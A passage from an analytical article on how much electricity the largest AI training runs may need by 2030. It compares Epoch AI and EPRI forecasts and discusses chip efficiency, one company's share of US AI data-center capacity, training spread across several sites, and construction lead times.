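| 1 | 0.37 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 1.3 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 9.8 |
| 5 | 1.84 | 3.2 | 9.5 | 8.1 | 24 |
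| 10 | 3.67 | 6.3 | 19 | 16 | 49 |

With GB200 chips, a developer would need 10 GW for 300 days to match the compute Epoch AI expected from 5 GW. But the fourfold improvement over the H100 that Epoch AI assumed still looks reasonable. EPRI calculates that efficiency rose 27% a year between the H100 and Nvidia's next generation. At that rate, new chips would be four times as efficient as the H100 around the end of 2028. A campus that opens in stages from 2027 would have a mixture of older and newer chips.

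Real campuses may deliver less computing power per gigawatt than the table suggests. Epoch AI credited Amazon's New Carlisle campus with the computing power of about 700,000 H100s at about 1.1 GW. The same amount of electricity would run GB200s equivalent to about a million H100s. Amazon's use of its own Trainium chips there probably explains part of the difference.

The table also shows how much a power shortage could delay training. If the trend is fourfold growth a year, a developer limited to 2 GW instead of 5 GW would reach a given size of training run about eight months late. The delay would grow if the shortage persisted while the trend required more and more power.

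### How much AI capacity one company can use

A developer with several campuses could in principle use them all for one run. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 how much power the best-supplied company might gather this way. It started from about 40 GW of US data-center capacity and assumed growth of 15% a year, to 90 GW by 2030. Ordinary computing would grow 8% a year and take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The largest company might have a third of that and devote 80% of its share to one training run:

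$$30\ \text{GW} \times 33\% \times 80\% \approx 8\ \text{GW}.$$

These percentages apply to AI data centers, not to the national grid's 1,281 GW of generating capacity. Epoch AI estimated a single lab's share at 10 to 40%, based on who owned AI chips around the start of 2024, when Meta had reportedly bought a quarter of the H100s shipped to major companies. Its final estimate had a much wider range, from 2 to 45 GW.

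The 30 GW estimate is sensitive to how fast ordinary computing grows, because that demand is subtracted from the total. If ordinary computing grew 11% a year, the top of the range Epoch AI found in other forecasts, it would need about 69 GW and leave only 21 GW for AI. But the estimate seems too low, not too high. By Epoch AI's count, AI data centers worldwide already had about 30 GW of capacity in late 2025. EPRI assumed that half of the world's AI capacity is in the United States and cited a dataset of large clusters in which the American share is 75%. At those shares, the United States would have had 15 to 22 GW by the end of 2025. EPRI's projection of more than 50 GW by 2030 is therefore more plausible.

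The company share looks too high for a single AI lab. Epoch AI has since concluded that frontier labs probably don't use most AI computing power. It converted OpenAI's disclosed power capacity into about 1.7 million H100 equivalents. Even if these were all H100s, they would need only 2.9 GW, or 13 to 19% of the US total. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that OpenAI may have had a narrow lead over Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, with Anthropic well behind both.

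Ownership is also a poor guide to who can train on the chips. Google rents many of its chips to cloud customers and uses others for its own products, so its lab controls only some of them. SpaceX owns the Colossus 1 campus in Memphis, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the campus's user.

The 80% for training was a theoretical estimate. Epoch AI argued that a lab should spend about as much computation on serving a model as on training it. If each new training run is four times the size of the last, training the next model takes four times as much of the lab's capacity as serving the current one, which seems to be where the 80% comes from.

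Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing provides a partial test. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that serving customers took at most 27% of the company's computing costs in the first half of 2026, while training, research and internal use took at least 66%. The 66% includes experiments, smaller models and employees' own use of Claude, so the largest training run must have received less. EPRI cites a report that OpenAI's projected spending for 2024 was $3 billion on training, $2 billion on serving users and $1 billion on research, which puts training at half. But these shares are averages over months, and a lab could concentrate its chips on one run for part of that time.

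If American AI capacity reaches 50 GW and one company controls 20% of it and devotes half of its share to a single training run, that run would use 5 GW. Applying Epoch AI's original shares to the same 50 GW would give 13 GW. Epoch AI's own estimate of 8 GW falls between the two because its low estimate of total capacity partly offset its high estimate of the shares.

The leading labs' share could rise by 2030. Computing expenditure is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Chip supply also looks less tight than it did in 2024. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, more than OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025.

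### The EPRI and Epoch AI forecast

The joint forecast, published in August 2025, estimates how much power developers will want for their largest runs. EPRI expects each of these to need 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and more than 4 GW by 2030. Epoch AI gives the full range for 2030 as 4 to 16 GW. The underlying formula is

$$\text{power growth} = \frac{\text{compute growth}}{\text{efficiency growth} \times \text{duration growth}}.$$

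Training compute has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. EPRI assumes this will continue while efficiency improves by 33 to 52% a year and training runs get 10 to 20% longer each year. The 52% figure includes a one-time doubling from the switch to 8-bit numbers, which developers may not fully achieve. In a simulation that draws repeatedly from these ranges, power grows by a factor of 2.6 a year, with an 80% range of 2.2 to 2.9.

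EPRI's central forecast is faster than the historical rate of about 2.2, mainly because EPRI expects training runs to lengthen more slowly. In the past, developers lengthened the largest runs by around 50% a year, which reduced the number of chips they needed at once. At 15% a year, a 100-day run would grow to 200 days by 2030, much shorter than the 300 days in Epoch AI's 2024 case.

We can find which assumption matters most by varying each one while holding the other two at the middle of their ranges. The table starts from 80 MW in early 2025, the value that best reproduces EPRI's range for 2030. With all three assumptions at their middle values, the result is about 9 GW.

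| Assumption varied | Yearly growth | Power per run in 2030 (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.6 to 4.9 times | 4.2 to 19.4 |
| Energy efficiency | 33% to 52% | 12.5 to 6.4 |
| Duration | 10% to 20% | 11.2 to 7.2 |

Compute growth matters most by a wide margin, and there are reasons to doubt that it can stay at a factor of 4.2 a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading systems grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, doubling every nine months. Record performance at a single site has since grown faster, by a factor of 3.3 a year, doubling every seven months. Training compute grew faster than either, partly because developers also made their runs longer.

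If runs lengthen by only 15% a year, clusters growing at these rates would support compute growth of 2.9 to 3.8 times a year. EPRI's formula then gives 1.4 to 5.2 GW in 2030 instead of 9 GW. Linking several sites could raise that range, since these growth rates describe individual clusters. Developers could just as well respond to the limit on duration with smaller training runs as with larger clusters. EPRI acknowledges this by warning that its three growth rates are not independent.

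*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, similarly projects that training runs could demand up to 1 GW in one location by 2028 and up to 8 GW by 2030 if scaling trends persist.

### Training across several sites

Developers could get around the limits of a single site by training one model at several sites. A model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In each training step, the chips process a batch of text and compute a gradient, which indicates how to change every parameter. In the simplest method, data parallelism, each site holds a full copy of the model and processes part of the batch. The sites then combine their gradients and make the same changes to their copies. At every step, they must exchange gradients about as large as the model, though they don't need to exchange the text.

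*Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10 GW design. It places data centers beside 23 gas plants in the eastern half of the country, each with roughly 300 to 800 MW of unused capacity, and connects them with a 4,800 km ring of fiber. The data centers would train a model with 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens (word fragments). At 30% utilization, their GB200 chips would perform about $5 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP in 100 days, about 100 times the compute of the largest known training run.

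Each step processes 1.1 billion tokens and takes about 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI allows the exchange to add no more than 5%, or about a quarter of a second. Two things take up that time:

- Delay depends on distance. Light takes about 5 microseconds to cross a kilometer of fiber, so a signal needs 24 milliseconds to go around the ring.
- Bandwidth determines how long the data takes to send. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient is about 1.15 petabits, or 1.15 million gigabits. A connection of 6 petabits per second transmits it in about 190 milliseconds.

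The total is just under 220 milliseconds, so a run of 100 days would take at most five days longer. The connection would have 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. The whole network would cost only about $410 million, compared with about $90 billion to build the data centers and another $150 billion for the racks of chips.

The weakest assumption is probably the batch size. Bigger batches mean fewer exchanges, but beyond a certain size they improve each step only a little. Epoch AI extrapolated its batch size of 1.1 billion tokens from published experiments. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with published training methods, used at most 63 million. With batches that small, each step would last only 0.27 seconds, and a 0.22-second exchange could make the run about 80% longer. More bandwidth would help, but the 24-millisecond delay alone would exceed the 5% target. Developers could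 reduce the slowdown by exchanging part of the gradient while the chips calculate the rest.

Newer training methods need less communication between chips. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and learns from the results, and chips in different places can generate the attempts separately. Epoch AI expects much of the computation in a future 10 GW run to go to reinforcement learning and generating synthetic training data. Its design assumes only conventional training on text, which needs more communication, to make the test deliberately hard.

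Published demonstrations of training across data centers are much smaller. In May 2025, NVIDIA tested training of a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart. EPRI reports that Google trained its Gemini 1.5 models at data centers in several metropolitan areas, though Google has not said how far apart they were. SemiAnalysis describes three Google sites around Omaha, about 15 miles from one another, and a fourth about 50 miles away in Lincoln. It expected the four to form a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026. Microsoft has said it also wants to train across distant regions. None of these cases shows that training will work reliably with several gigawatts spread over thousands of kilometers.

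Volunteers and small companies also train models over the ordinary internet. Epoch AI finds that the computation used in these projects is growing about 20-fold a year, but that they are unlikely to gather enough to train a frontier model this decade.

### Does spreading out solve the power problem?

Splitting a training run among sites makes grid connections easier to find, because many substations that could never carry 5 GW can carry 500 MW, but the run still needs as much power in total. Epoch AI's 23 sites have barely 10 GW of unused capacity between them, a figure it calculated from the plants' low annual generation. The largest, in Maryland, produces only 2% of its maximum annual output because it runs only at peak times, when the region needs it most. Most of the sites are also in PJM's territory, where the last two capacity auctions fell short. The 10 GW design would therefore need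 new plants to get firm service. Without them, it would have to cut its use during the same emergencies as any other flexible customer. Epoch AI says these specific plants are unlikely to have that much capacity available and uses them only to illustrate what might be possible.

Spreading training across several sites makes power cuts easier to manage. If one site loses power, the others can take over its share of each batch and continue training more slowly. This helps less when a cold spell affects most of the sites at once.

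A developer also has to control all the sites, and preferably fill them with similar chips. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, which probably makes its capacity harder to combine. More sites also mean more permits, more connections that can fail and more complicated software. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to prefer one large campus as long as they can get the power, and to use distributed clusters mainly for runs above 10 GW.

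A run of about 5 GW may be more practical on two or three large campuses than on 23 small ones. If Microsoft linked Fairwater Wisconsin at its expected 2028 size to Fairwater Atlanta at its June 2026 size, it would have 2.9 GW of IT power for one run, without a site larger than those already under construction. A single 5 GW campus is therefore less necessary than the forecasts for individual runs suggest, but a 5 GW run would still be hard without campuses of 1 to 2 GW.

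### Known runs and longer lead times

Known training runs have not kept up with these forecasts. When Epoch AI summarized its data in mid-2026, the largest was still xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. *Frontier training power draw*, by the writer Dror Poleg, charts the same data and shows the record power draw at just over 100 MW in August 2026. EPRI's growth rates would have put it at roughly 280 to 440 MW by then.

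Larger training runs may have taken place without being disclosed. Companies rarely publish enough for outsiders to estimate the size of a run, and the data lag because a model comes out months after its training starts. The hardware for a much larger run exists. At 40% utilization with 8-bit numbers, chips equivalent to 700,000 H100s would perform about $5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP in 100 days, ten times Grok 4's total. Nobody outside the companies knows whether any of them has used a whole gigawatt campus for a single run.

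The growth rate needed to reach $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP by the end of 2030 depends heavily on the size of the largest training run at the end of 2026. If that run is still the size of Grok 4, training compute would have to grow by a factor of 4.5 each year. If a developer has already completed a run ten times larger, a factor of 2.5 would be enough.

Epoch AI argues in an essay on lead times that growth is likely to slow. Buying chips takes a developer about half a year. Building a data center takes one to two years, a very large power plant two to three, and a new chip factory four to five. Each tenfold increase in scale therefore adds about a year between planning a model and releasing it. Investors will want to see the returns from one stage before paying for the next, so the cycle gets longer. On the trend at the time, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of computing hardware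 around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this until around 2035.

The size of that delay depends on how long investors wait. Going from OpenAI's $15 billion of hardware to $1 trillion takes a little less than two tenfold steps, which would add about two years if each step were counted once. Epoch AI gets five years because it lets the delays accumulate as the scale increases. Anthropic's recent contracts suggest that some companies don't wait. According to Tom's Hardware, it has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing capacity, and its five largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year, more than twice its annualized mid-2026 revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But companies that buy so far ahead of their revenue could have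 to stop suddenly if sales disappoint.

The physical part of the argument has become stronger. The essay allowed two to three years for a very large power plant, but by December 2026 GE Vernova was selling turbine slots for 2030 and later. Growth in new computing capacity has also slowed since 2023, from about sixfold a year to 2.5-fold, though Epoch AI finds no statistically significant slowdown since 2024. Campuses opening now result from decisions made in 2024 and 2025, so current growth is weak evidence about the effect of today's waiting times.

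The essay makes an exception for training runs, which could keep growing fivefold a year for another one or two years if labs devoted more of their existing chips to training. A lab can do this only until training takes nearly all of its capacity. Anthropic already spends at least two-thirds of its computing budget on training, research and internal use, so it could increase that share by half at most.

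### Power supply as an assumption

The 4 to 16 GW range estimates what developers would use if the trend continued and they could get the power. None of these models tests whether anyone can build the power supply. In 2024, Epoch AI based its figures on the growth that utilities and analysts expected, and assumed that developers could not get more. EPRI extrapolates demand for training and states that it does not model supply limits in detail. It also says that 10 GW training runs may not be feasible by 2030, even across several sites.

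The forecasts are also less independent than they look. Developers plan campuses partly because they expect compute to keep growing. Utilities add the developers' requests to their demand forecasts, and Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of the available power relied partly on utilities' forecasts. EPRI cites the planned campuses as evidence that its own projection is credible. If developers have overestimated the returns from larger training runs, all of these numbers will be too high.
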